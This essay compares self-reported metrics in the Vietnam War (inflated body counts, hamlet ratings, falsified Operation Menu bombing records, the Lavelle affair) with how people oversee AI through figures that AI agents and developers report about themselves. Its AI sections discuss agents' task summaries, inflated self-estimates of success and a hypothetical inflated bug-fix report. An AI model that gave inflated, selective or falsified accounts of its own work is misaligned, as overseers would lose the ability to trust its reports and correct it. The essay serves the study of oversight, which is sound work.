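# Overseeing AI through metrics reported by the overseen: lessons from Vietnam War data

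## Who produces the figures an overseer relies on

Armies, companies and governments judge much of their work by figures, which usually come from the people who did the work. An *overseer* is whoever must judge another party's work and can approve, correct or stop it. The *overseen party* is the unit, AI model, team or company whose work the overseer judges. A *self-reported metric* is a figure that the overseen party produces about its own work, such as a factory's count of its accidents or a battalion's count of the enemies it has killed.

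Overseers commonly rely on figures reported by those they oversee, and this is often harmless. It becomes risky when the overseer has no practical way to check directly and the overseen party gains from a good figure. Both conditions held for the United States in the Vietnam War. From 1965 to 1973, American combat troops fought in South Vietnam, alongside its army, against the guerrillas of the National Liberation Front (the Viet Cong) and regular troops from North Vietnam. The historian Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, puts the peak of American strength there at 543,000, in April 1969. Officials in Washington tracked what those forces achieved largely through statistics the forces compiled themselves. Historians have since compared many of these statistics with other evidence. People who oversee AI systems also rely on self-reported metrics, most of which have not been checked in this way.

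### A report as a true value plus an error

One can write any report as

R = T + e

where R is the reported figure, T the quantity the overseer wants to know, and e the error. The error has two parts, e = b + r. The bias, b, leans the same way from report to report. The random error, r, falls sometimes above and sometimes below, and comes to zero on average.

Suppose 100 advisers each estimate the share of villagers who side with the government, and each is typically 10 percentage points too high or too low. If their errors are independent, the average of all 100 is typically off by only 1 point, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of reports (10/√100). But if every adviser also overstates support by 5 points, the average will be about 5 points too high. Using 10,000 advisers would not reduce that bias, but it would make the overseer more confident in the wrong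 figure.

A steady bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a single report. Leaving random error aside, the change between two reports is R₂ − R₁ = (T₂ − T₁) + (b₂ − b₁), where R is the reported score, T is the true score and b is the bias. If the advisers are 5 points too optimistic both times, the bias cancels. If they are 5 points too optimistic in January and 8 in June, the reports overstate progress by 3 points.

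Reported figures can be biased even when nobody lies. Late in 1967 MACV (Military Assistance Command, Vietnam, the American headquarters in Saigon) discovered that it had understated South Vietnamese combat deaths since at least the start of 1966. Its numbers came from South Vietnamese reports that counted only men who died promptly and missed those who died of their wounds after reaching medical care. According to Moïse, the correction raised the 1966 total from 9,469 to 11,953. The reports had erred in the same direction for a whole year, and the low totals encouraged American complaints that the South Vietnamese were not doing their share of the fighting.

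MACV could correct that figure once it knew the cause, but it could not do the same for the size of South Vietnam's forces. Some South Vietnamese commanders listed soldiers who were not serving and pocketed their pay. General William Westmoreland, who led MACV from 1964 to 1968, thought these "ghosts" might make up 10 per cent of nominal strength, while John Paul Vann, a long-serving American adviser, thought 20 per cent. The official total at the end of 1967 was 643,000, so the two guesses differ by about 64,000 men.

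Comparing observers with one another is a limited check, because observers who share a bias can agree and still be wrong. In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, a report for the US Army on its monthly ratings of Vietnamese hamlets, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) distinguished reliability (whether observers agree) from validity (whether they are right), and held that nobody could prove validity without some absolute standard of truth.

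Theory also gives a reason to expect the bias to be upward. *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) presents a formal model of an agent working under an imperfect measure of success, with the Second World War and Vietnam as illustrations. How informative the measure is depends on how far it differs from real success, while the incentives it creates depend on whether a little more effort changes the measure and real success by different amounts. In the model, overseers who give too little thought to these incentives receive information with a systematic positive bias.

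### Why the United States measured the war by numbers

In the Second World War, commanders could judge much of their progress from a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its progress in Vietnam, opens with the Normandy landings of 1944 because the Allies could count troops ashore and territory taken. The Vietnam War had no front line. In Operation Attleboro, a sweep through Tay Ninh province in the autumn of 1966, American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a Viet Cong division. The division withdrew towards its bases in Cambodia, and the Viet Cong came back once the American combat units had left. The map looked much as before, so the casualty figure was the obvious thing to report.

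American strategy made such counts matter more. MACV never had permission for large ground invasions of Laos or North Vietnam, so it relied heavily on *attrition*, wearing down the enemy's forces inside the South until they passed what Westmoreland called the crossover point, where losses would exceed replacements. Recognising that point required estimates of both. The other main policy was *pacification*, the effort to bring the South Vietnamese countryside under government control, first with military security and then with local administration, schools, clinics and help for farmers. To judge its progress, an overseer needed some way to tell a controlled village from a contested one. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) describes the reporting systems of those years as creations of policy-makers and generals who wanted to measure progress in these two policies.

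At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, gave Westmoreland's command, MACV, six goals for the year. *Planning for a War in Paradise* (Daddis, 2019) lists them. MACV was to wear down enemy forces at least as fast as they could put men in the field, raise the share of the population living in secure areas to 60 per cent, open half of the critical roads and railways (up from a fifth), and pacify another 235,000 people in priority areas. It also had a numerical target for destroying enemy bases, and a goal with no number, which was to defend the places the government already held. MACV would itself supply many of the figures Washington used to judge its progress.

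McNamara wanted numbers in any case, having begun his career with statistical analysis of Army Air Forces operations in the Second World War. *In Retrospect*, his memoir with VanDeMark, argues that "things you can count, you ought to count". It says that a plan needs monitoring and that, where there is no front line to track, other variables must be used instead. McNamara's included weapons seized, prisoners taken, enemy dead, and traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route from the North.

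It is less clear how much McNamara himself was responsible for the reliance on statistics. Moïse doubts that the military would have been much less attached to them under someone else, since its briefings stayed full of statistics long after McNamara had gone. Daddis puts more weight on confusion about strategy. Officials could not agree on what kind of war they were fighting, so they relied on numbers. Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst, called it "an unusually statisticized war, precisely because everyone was groping for understanding". Daddis's explanation seems better, or at least more general, since it would apply to any overseer who is unsure what success looks like.

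MACV's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports covered force ratios, air sorties, weapons losses, road security and control of the population as well as body counts. On this evidence, the popular version in which the Army simply counted bodies is wrong. Daddis faults the command for collecting too much data and seldom tying any of it to an objective. In 1962 Edward Lansdale, a counter-insurgency specialist at the Pentagon, suggested asking how villagers regarded government troops and what consequences they faced for giving those troops information. MACV instead gave McNamara the percentages of territory and population under control (14.7 and 18.1 for the government), which he found more suitable.

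### From the hamlet to Washington

Three metrics recur in the history of the war. The *body count* was the number of enemy dead that units reported after combat. The *order of battle* was MACV's official estimate of enemy units and their strength. The *Hamlet Evaluation System*, or HES, gave every hamlet a monthly grade to measure how far the government controlled and served the countryside.

An HES figure started with a district adviser, an American posted to one of South Vietnam's roughly 250 districts. From January 1967 the adviser rated each hamlet in the district against standard criteria. American staff at the province reviewed the ratings and sent them to Saigon, where, as Pool and colleagues describe, MACV compiled them by computer. The first report covered 11,830 hamlets, about 47 for each district, and was dated 15 March, though it described conditions on 31 January. According to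 NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation*, the US National Archives' guide to the surviving files, the hamlet ratings were then combined into figures for each village, district, province and military region, and finally for the whole country. Combat reports also passed up through several levels, from the field unit through brigade and division to MACV, then to the Pentagon and the White House.

The order of battle described the enemy, but it was still a self-reported metric because Washington used MACV's estimate of enemy strength to judge whether MACV's strategy was working. The same became true of pacification figures in May 1967. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 8*, from the Defense Department's internal history of the war, traces the reorganisations that ended with the American pacification agency, CORDS, under Westmoreland's control. From then on, the same headquarters was responsible for pacification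 and compiled the grades for it.

Almost every office in the chain of command both oversaw others and was overseen itself. A division commander judged battalions and reported to MACV, which judged divisions and reported to Washington. Errors could enter at any level. According to an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, the worst inaccuracies in the body count arose in the field, not at headquarters. But headquarters could also add errors unintentionally. One MACV office sent up a daily figure for Americans killed the day before, which covered only the deaths whose paperwork had already arrived. The weekly and monthly figures were quite accurate, but the daily one was often well below the true number, and Moïse thinks President Johnson probably did not understand this.

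Senior officials have little against which to check the reports they receive from subordinates. In the spring of 1967 Westmoreland concluded that the enemy had reached the crossover point, where its losses exceeded its replacements. But on 23 May the CIA reported that the enemy's main forces were still growing. McNamara and VanDeMark ask, "How were we to decide which interpretation to accept?" They add that officials were unsure even of the reports on which the interpretations rested. McNamara later judged that the CIA had been right about the enemy's staying power.

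### Three levels of self-report in AI

An AI model is a program that has learned its abilities from large amounts of data, and an *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. At the lowest level, a model reports on its own task. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex typically finish a job with a summary of what they changed and whether the tests passed. A programmer who reads the summary instead of the code is in roughly the same position as the province staff who received the district adviser's ratings.

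One level up, a team reports on its own model. The developer's staff test the model for dangerous abilities and run it on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that give comparable scores. Managers use the results to decide whether to release the model. The company then publishes many of the results in a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Outside testers contribute to some system cards. For the rest, the company's own employees choose the tests and decide how many attempts the model gets.

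AI companies report to the public or to a government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish information about the risks of new models and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who raise concerns and lets members of the public report incidents. But the state still depends on the company to notice most internal incidents, classify them as critical and report them.

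As in Vietnam, each level relies on figures from the level below. Teams use models to grade other models' answers, and a company's filing draws on what its teams recorded, so a bias in the grading can reach a regulator uncorrected. But AI overseers have one advantage over their counterparts in Vietnam, because nobody could repeat a firefight, while someone with access to a model can often rerun a test.

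### Five ways a self-reported figure can mislead

In a hypothetical example, a software team's AI agent spends a month on 100 reported bugs, of which 60 are spelling mistakes on the screen and 40 are crashes. The agent fixes 58 spelling mistakes and 2 crashes, so an accurate report would show 60 bugs fixed.

- *Inflation* is a lean towards favourable figures where counting leaves room for judgement: 15 crashes now happen less often, and the team counts them as fixed and reports 75.
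- *Falsification* means entering in the record something that did not happen, or hiding what did: the team logs ten repairs that the agent never made.
- *Selective counting* means changing a total by choosing which categories, cases or tests it includes: the team strikes 20 unfixed crashes off the list and reports 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent.
- An *aggregation error* is a misleading total or average that comes from grading, weighting or combining reports, even accurate ones: "60 per cent fixed" is correct, and gives a spelling mistake the same weight as a crash.
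- The *target effect* (Goodhart's law to economists, Campbell's law to social scientists) is a measure's loss of value because people or systems work to raise it: managers offer a bonus for each fixed bug, and the team sends the agent to look for more spelling mistakes.

McNamara and VanDeMark attribute inaccurate reports from South Vietnamese forces to conscious attempts to mislead, too much optimism, and the difficulty of gauging progress. These correspond fairly well to falsification, inflation and random error. The list omits selective counting, aggregation error and the target effect, none of which requires a false entry. In the equation, falsification and inflation add to the bias b, while selective counting replaces T with a different quantity. Under the target effect, the report may match T exactly, and T may really be rising, while the software gets no better. A manager who checked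 every entry in the team's log would catch the ten invented repairs and could argue about the fifteen crashes, but would find nothing wrong with the extra spelling corrections.

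## Inflated figures in the body count and in AI self-estimates

After a fight in Vietnam, the American commander on the spot radioed in the number of enemy dead. In the simplest case, soldiers had walked the ground and counted the bodies. Often they could not, because the enemy had carried off the dead, the unit had to keep moving, or the dead lay several miles away where artillery had hit them. Moïse thinks fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died in the war did so where American or South Vietnamese troops could have counted the bodies. Headquarters still expected a number, and much of the inflation in the body count came from how commanders arrived at one.

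### How a count grew

Even a commander who could see the bodies had to decide which had been soldiers. Many guerrillas wore no uniform, and civilians died in the crossfire. According to Moïse, officers commonly counted those civilians as enemy troops. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017), a War on the Rocks article on the body count, quotes Robert Gard, an officer who served in Vietnam, on the tendency "to count every body as an enemy soldier" once the count measures success. An officer could inflate the count this way without inventing any deaths, by counting every doubtful case as an enemy soldier.

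Askonas also lists double counting among the ways officers raised their figures. If two units fought side by side and each reported the same ten bodies, the headquarters adding up their reports would record twenty. Units had a reason to compete for the credit. One officer told interviewers for the US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) that he had almost come to blows with an adviser to a South Vietnamese unit over a severed arm, because whoever got the arm could claim the body.

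Officers in the same study described brigade commanders who called the day's count inadequate and sent units back to count again. Such recounts can inflate a figure even if everyone counts honestly. Suppose that 20 enemy soldiers lie dead after a fight, and that an honest count in thick jungle is equally likely to be 15, 20 or 25. Over many such fights, the counts average 20, which is correct. But if the brigade orders a recount whenever the figure is below 20, only 20s and 25s are reported, and the average rises to 22.5, which is 12.5 per cent too high.

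MACV then made an addition of its own. To estimate the enemy's total losses, it assumed that for every 100 known dead another 28 men would die of their wounds after leaving the battlefield or would be permanently disabled. By 1967 it had raised the 28 to 35. In symbols,

L = B × (1 + m)

where L is the estimated loss, B the body count, and m the allowance for wounds, first 0.28 and later 0.35.

The allowance was reasonable in principle, since wounded men do die, but it multiplied any error in B. If a division reported 100 dead but had killed only 60, MACV's later formula gave 135 losses where an accurate count would have given 81, so 40 false bodies became 54 false losses. The change in m alone raised estimated losses for a body count of 100,000 from 128,000 to 135,000, an increase of more than 5 per cent with no change on the battlefield. Anyone comparing an early total with a later one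 would have needed to know about the new multiplier to avoid mistaking the increase for progress.

### "Make one up"

H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, had earlier commanded a battalion in Vietnam. In 1991 he recalled that after a battle, someone would radio him for the body count. When he said he didn't know it, the caller would reply, "Well, make one up. We have to report a body count" (quoted in Moïse). Eventually he would say 250 to end the conversation.

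On the definitions used here, Schwarzkopf's report of a *body count* of 250 was falsification, because nobody had counted the bodies. That would be so even if exactly 250 men had died. He had just been in the battle and presumably had some idea of its scale, so "perhaps 250" would have been an estimate, and leaning towards the high end would have been inflation. Schwarzkopf seems to have seen his report as falsification too, since he said that he and other officers knew they "had lied about body count".

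A better test of where inflation ends is the procedure behind the number. An officer who counts twelve bodies in farmers' clothes and enters twelve guerrillas can say which twelve he means, and another officer can dispute whether they were guerrillas. Schwarzkopf's 250 can't be disputed in this way because it doesn't refer to particular bodies.

Other cases were clearly falsification. The journalist Deborah Nelson describes how Sergeant Roy Bumgarner killed two teenage duck-herders and an irrigation worker in a rice paddy in Binh Dinh province in 1969. He had one of his men set off a grenade by their heads, left weapons beside the bodies and reported three enemy dead. Nelson and her colleagues heard that he was in a body-count competition at the time. One of the few checks headquarters had was to compare enemy dead with weapons captured, and the planted weapons would have defeated it. The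 same comparison later raised doubts about Operation Speedy Express. Angry villagers demanded an investigation, and a court martial convicted Bumgarner. He was fined $582, reduced in rank and allowed to re-enlist.

A clerk at MACV in Saigon who received a figure of 250 could not tell whether a platoon had walked the ground to count bodies or a tired battalion commander had given a number to end a radio call. This makes it hard to say how much of the error in the body count was inflation and how much was falsification. Finding out required asking the officers who might have known.

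### What the officers said

Douglas Kinnard was MACV's chief of operations analysis in 1966 and 1967, retired as a brigadier general, and became a political scientist. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. He published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*.

Secondary accounts disagree about both the response rate and the main finding. *Post-War Truth Telling* (Jones, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of the generals, about 111 people, replied. The bookseller World of Books gives 67 per cent in its description of the book. Jones's figure is preferable because his article works through the survey with page references, while the other figure comes from sales copy.

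In Kinnard's survey, 61 per cent of those who replied described the body count as "often inflated". Some later accounts misreport their answer as "grossly exaggerated", a phrase that one general wrote in his comments and that Kinnard used when he summarised the survey for a newspaper. "Grossly" describes how far the reports were too high, but Kinnard asked only about how many were.

Of the 173 generals, 64 per cent responded, and 61 per cent of those, about 68 people, said the counts were often inflated. The share of all 173 who thought so could be anywhere from 39 per cent, if none of the other generals agreed, to 75 per cent, if all of them did. Even 39 per cent is remarkable for a group that had received these counts from subordinates and passed them on.

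Their written comments suggest that they meant more than optimism. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reproduces several. One general said that many commanders filed false reports to avoid losing their commands. Another wrote of a division commander "whose reports I never believed or trusted". That general could discount the division's reports, but its figures would still have gone into MACV's total at face value, because a superior's private distrust was not recorded with them. Anonymity probably helped the generals be frank. According to Jones, Westmoreland telephoned Kinnard several times after the book came out to find out who had made a particular remark, and Kinnard would not tell him.

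The generals were looking back on a war that was going badly, and some may have wanted to blame the junior officers who did the counting or the officials who demanded the counts. The War College study is useful because it reached lower-ranking officers while the war was still on. Westmoreland commissioned it in April 1970, when he was the Army's Chief of Staff. The College collected questionnaires from 415 officers, about 250 of whom also joined group discussions, mostly at Army schools. It acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Many had been selected for advanced schooling because of their good records.

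A panel of judges sorted the written comments by theme. The most common theme, raised by 189 of the 415 officers, was the distortion of reports. The officers most often cited the efficiency report, the form on which the Army rated its own officers. They also cited body counts, pacification reports and figures for soldiers absent without leave, so the 189 is not a count of those who complained about body counts.

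The strongest testimony about body counts comes from the debriefing of one of the four two-man teams that led the discussions. Young combat officers recently back from Vietnam had told this team about daily quotas and their concern that the President was making decisions on invalid information. The team's summary was that "Nobody out there believes the body count." This testimony is second-hand, and the team visited only some of the posts, but it agrees with what the generals said four years later. The young officers and the generals had different reasons to shift the blame, yet both groups thought that inflated counts were common. Neither group could say how large the inflation was, because neither had a second count for comparison.

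On 29 November 1967, Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, sent President Johnson a document catalogued as *MACV Study of the Accuracy of Enemy Body Count* (1967). The study came from MACV, the headquarters that also supplied the count.

### Why the total may still have been about right

Moïse and Askonas both doubt that the American total for enemy dead was far too high, although this testimony suggests it was.

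Moïse accepts that individual body counts were wildly exaggerated. But he points out that other enemy dead went uncounted: soldiers killed by bombing, artillery fire or disease, and those whose comrades carried them away. He judges that the uncounted dead at least roughly equalled the invented ones, and perhaps outnumbered them. Askonas similarly argues that American estimates were probably not off by more than 15 or 20 per cent, because the largest share of the total came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more cautious than in infantry fights.

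These two explanations do not fit together very well. If it was seldom practical to inspect a bombed area afterwards, as Moïse says, the assessments of those areas are unlikely to have been especially accurate. Moïse's explanation seems more plausible because it does not depend on any of the field reports being good.

Vietnamese figures published since the war do not fully settle how inflated the American body count was. The official American total for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765 enemy killed, which Defense Department officials thought should be cut by 30 per cent. Vietnam's Ministry of Defence has reported 849,018 military dead from 1955 to 1975. About a third died outside combat, leaving some 566,000 combat deaths. At least 300,000 soldiers are still missing. The American total was about 10 per cent too high if all the missing died in combat and are not among the reported dead, and nearly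 70 per cent too high if the reported dead already include them. Askonas's margin is therefore possible, but it depends on a favourable reading of the Vietnamese numbers. MACV also compared its figures with captured enemy documents during the war.

Even if the total had been exactly right, it would have been useless for judging any one unit, because one unit's undercount could cancel another's overcount. For example, one battalion might fight mostly with artillery and report only the bodies it found, while another fought less and invented enough bodies to make up for those the first had missed.

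| | Enemy killed | Bodies found | Bodies invented | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion A | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Battalion B | 40 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 80 | 140 |

The 80 invented bodies cancel the 80 that nobody found, so the total of 140 is correct. But a division commander reading the reports will conclude that B is two and a half times as effective as A, when A is actually more effective. He may promote B's commander and advise A to copy B's methods. According to Moïse, a low body count harmed an officer's chances of promotion, so MACV used the figures to compare officers, the purpose for which they were least reliable.

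The errors cancel only in the total because they fall on different units. Uncounted dead lower the figures of units that kill at a distance and report honestly, while invented dead raise the figures of units willing to invent them. An overseer who sees only the total cannot tell which units to believe.

The balance can also shift over time. If commanders come under more pressure next year and B invents 110 bodies instead of 80, the reported total rises from 140 to 170 even though the enemy has lost no more men than before. A total that was right by coincidence one year may be wrong the next, and MACV's strategy of attrition depended on the trend.

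Askonas thinks the inflation mattered less than it might have, because MACV's worst mistake in the crossover calculation was to greatly underestimate how many losses the enemy would accept and how far the enemy could control those losses by declining to fight. On his account, even an accurate body count would not have saved the strategy. That seems right about how Washington and Saigon used the total, but it does not justify using the count to rate battalions.

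### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The officers in Vietnam worked under pressure, and their careers depended on the result. An experiment with computer programmers shows that people can inflate a figure considerably even without pressure or a career at stake.

In the first half of 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Without random assignment, developers would have kept AI for the tasks that suited it, and nobody could have separated the effect of the tool from the ease of the task.

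Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. In the equation R = T + e, the reported time saving R was 20 per cent and the true saving T was minus 19 per cent, so the error e was 39 percentage points.

The developers had no obvious motive to overestimate how much AI helped them. METR paid them $150 an hour whether or not it did, and no superior was asking for a better number. Most likely, working with AI felt fast, and they had no way to compare a finished task with the same task done without it. A battalion commander knew when he had not counted the bodies, whereas the developers seem to have believed their own estimates.

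The size of the slowdown is less certain than the fact that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed. METR's confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The tasks were also selected. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admitted holding back important or daunting work, to avoid the risk of having to do it without AI, and large open-ended projects on which AI might have helped more. This weakens any claim that AI slowed the developers' work as a whole. It does much less to explain the gap between what they believed and what METR measured, because their forecasts were about the same tasks that METR timed.

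METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, and the results show how a measurement can become less reliable. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that the new experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for the original developers (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less for the new ones (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and both intervals include zero.

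METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed the keenest users and the tasks on which developers expected the largest gains. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but cannot say by how much. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the 18 per cent as a new finding.

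The 39-point error dates from early 2025, so it should not be subtracted from what developers report about today's much stronger tools. Their reports may be partly true, but there is no longer a way to tell how much, because the independent figure became biased downward just as the self-reports became more favourable.

Self-reports have meanwhile kept rising. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and made them 3 times as fast. Looking back, they estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period when the first trial found a slowdown. The two studies covered different people, and value is not the same as speed, so the results do not directly contradict each other, though they do suggest caution. METR found the answers mostly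 consistent with one another and discarded only 3 per cent of respondents for anomalies, but as with the hamlet ratings, consistency does not prove accuracy.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR suspects they had the earlier trial in mind. If so, knowing about a past error was enough to lower their estimates. Another possibility is that AI helps less with the kind of work METR does.

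### When an AI model rates AI work

An overseer can ask an AI agent for the same kind of estimate that a developer gives, and the agent's estimate is easier to check. The overseer asks the agent how likely it is to complete a task, lets it try, and then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Over many tasks, the average stated probability minus the actual success rate measures the inflation. An agent that gives itself an 80 per cent chance on average and completes 50 tasks out of 100 is inflating by 30 percentage points. The overseer can also ask for the estimate after the attempt, which is closer to a body count because the agent is then reporting on work it has already done.

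The argument about the two battalions also applies to this measure. Suppose an agent states a 60 per cent chance of success for each of 100 tasks and completes 60 of them. Its inflation is zero, but its estimates don't help a programmer decide which 40 tasks to redo, because the agent gave the same estimate for its successes and its failures. Useful self-estimates must also be higher for the tasks the agent completes than for those it does not. An overseer who looks only at the average would miss this.

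Companies have begun to publish estimates for which no such check is available. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company was reporting on its own work, and the figure rests on its own models' ratings of how much of that work to credit to a model of the same family.

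The word "led" leaves at least as much room for judgement as "enemy dead". If a researcher picks the question and Claude designs and runs the experiments, either could be said to have led. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts the verb in quotation marks, but KSL's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, leaves them out. Readers of the KSL headline could easily take the figure for something Anthropic had counted.

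None of this shows that the 26 per cent figure is inflated. Showing that would require a second estimate of the same work, as METR had for its developers in 2025. A battalion commander did not have mixed motives about the body count, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would want a high or low figure. A high figure impresses investors and customers. It may also alarm regulators, though a company that warns about the speed of AI progress might welcome that too.

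The rise since February is probably better supported than the level, because a constant bias distorts a trend less. If the rater always doubled Claude's share, the true share would still have risen from less than half a per cent to 13 per cent. This assumes that Anthropic used the same rating model and the same definition of leading in both months. If a newer model did the later ratings, that change could account for some of the increase, much as MACV's loss figures rose when 28 became 35.

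## Falsified records of bombing and invented AI results

An entry is falsified, rather than inflated, if the reporter knew it was false and no honest reading of the reporting rules would have allowed it. An officer who counts a dead farmer as a guerrilla may have doubts, but the rules left the decision to him, so his count is inflation. A clerk who types 52 for 25 has made an entry that no rule allows, but doesn't know it is false, so it is a mistake.

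### Operation Menu

In early 1969, North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces were using bases in eastern Cambodia, an officially neutral country, to supply and direct the war in the South. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor at MACV, asked to bomb them with B-52s, the heaviest American bombers. President Nixon agreed in March, provided the raids stayed secret. Over the next fourteen months, in a campaign called Operation Menu, B-52s flew 3,875 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) against six bases with code names such as Breakfast and Lunch.

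Nalty (2000), in *Air War over South Vietnam*, an official Air Force history, explains how each strike produced two sets of reports.

1. Abrams sent two requests. One went through normal channels and named a target in South Vietnam near the border. The other went over a special link and named the real target in Cambodia.
2. The first request received routine approval, a title and a time. The second went to the Pacific commander, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, who could consult Nixon.
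3. The bomber commander on Guam planned the Cambodian strike but gave it the title and time of the South Vietnamese one. His staff briefed the crews for an attack in South Vietnam, and only the pilot and navigator of each aircraft knew for certain that they had crossed the border.
4. Radar operators on the ground, who had received the real target from a visiting officer, told the bombers when to release. They then destroyed their calculations and submitted the flight path that the bombers would have taken to the target in South Vietnam.
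5. A routine message gave the hours flown, fuel burned and bombs dropped. A secure message described the actual strike.

Supply staff used the routine message to restock fuel and bombs, so it had to report those accurately, and only the target location was false. An auditor who compared the reported sorties with the bombs taken from stock would have found no discrepancy. But according to Nalty, about one in five of the B-52 sorties listed for South Vietnam in this period actually hit Cambodia, so the official summaries overstated B-52 activity in the South by about a quarter.

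These entries were falsifications by both tests. At the radar station at Bien Hoa, Major Hal Knight burned every paper that showed the real location and filled in the report with coordinates the bombers had not hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017) reports how senior officials responded when this came out in 1973. Laird had approved "a separate reporting procedure" but denied authorising any falsification or knowing about the burning. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said the White House had neither ordered nor known of false records. General Earle Wheeler, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs, said the military had designed the system because Nixon demanded the tightest security. He denied any "intent to deceive", arguing that the key people in the chain of command knew the truth.

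Wheeler was right about the chain of command. Abrams, the Joint Chiefs and Laird all received accurate reports. But Congress was an overseer too, because it paid for the war and could cut off the money. By the summer of 1969 five of its members knew about the raids, and Laird told a few more. The other members did not know, nor did the Secretary of the Air Force. In March 1973 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for records of air operations in Cambodia, and the Pentagon's reply mentioned no B-52 attacks before May 1970. A later Pentagon report defended the system, but it accurately described the deception when it said that people with no need to know "could not perceive a difference between Menu and any other sorties".

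Menu is a harder case than the inflated body counts, in which subordinates misled their superiors. A superior who distrusts a body count can send someone to check it, but in Menu the superiors had asked for the false entry. Knight, the subordinate who objected, got two bad performance ratings because of his misgivings. The Air Force passed him over for promotion, and he resigned. The full Senate committee learned the truth only because he wrote to a senator in December 1972. The following July another senator, Harold Hughes, asked General George Brown, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force during the raids, whether American aircraft had struck Cambodia before May 1970. Brown asked for a closed session and said that they had.

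One purpose of the secrecy was to let Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, ignore the raids, and Nalty credits the silence with helping the United States and Cambodia restore diplomatic relations in July 1969. But Sihanouk had lost power by May 1970, and the Senate still received the wrong answer in 1973. The officials who prepared that answer may not have been lying. According to Moïse, the Pentagon repeatedly gave congressional committees information about bombing that it later discovered was inaccurate. A clerk who copied the official summaries in good faith would have repeated the falsehood.

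### The Lavelle affair

Under the bombing halt of 1968, American aircraft could not freely attack North Vietnam, but unarmed reconnaissance planes still flew over it with fighter escorts. The escorts were allowed to make "protective reaction" strikes on missile or gun sites in the southern part of North Vietnam if the sites fired on American aircraft or were "activated against" them. Whether a strike was legal therefore depended on what the site had done first, and the evidence of that came from the unit that made the strike.

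General John Lavelle took command of the Seventh Air Force in August 1971. On 23 January 1972 his aircraft bombed the airfield at Dong Hoi, from which North Vietnamese fighters could threaten B-52s. *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026) describes how the raid was reported. A crew radioed that the raid had succeeded and the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle, listening in the command post, said that they could not report "no reaction". Major General Alton Slay, his director of operations, then told the wing commander, Colonel Charles Gabriel, to report that the enemy had fired. The report form listed four kinds of enemy reaction: missiles, anti-aircraft artillery, small arms and fighters. Intelligence analysts had to choose one, and chose artillery.

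Lavelle later explained that he had meant radar. The North Vietnamese had linked their search radars to their missile sites, so a site could now fire after switching on its own radar for only a moment. He concluded that any aircraft over the North was always "activated against", and said that he should have told Slay to report a hostile radar reaction, although the form had no box for one.

The two tests give different results at different levels of command. If Lavelle's explanation is true, he read the rules in a way someone honestly could, and he gave a careless order. No honest reading of the rules justifies the form, on which the wing reported artillery fire after its own crew had reported none. By Gabriel's account, Slay told him to report a reaction each time, "regardless of whether or not there is a reaction". Unlike in Menu, perhaps no single person intended all of this falsehood.

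Sergeant Lonnie Franks, one of the analysts, wrote to his senator, Hughes. General John Ryan, the Air Force Chief of Staff, received a copy of the letter on 8 March 1972 and sent his Inspector General to Vietnam the next day. Ryan then relieved Lavelle of his command. The Air Force announced in April that Lavelle had retired "for personal and health reasons", and admitted in May, after a House inquiry had begun, that Ryan had relieved him.

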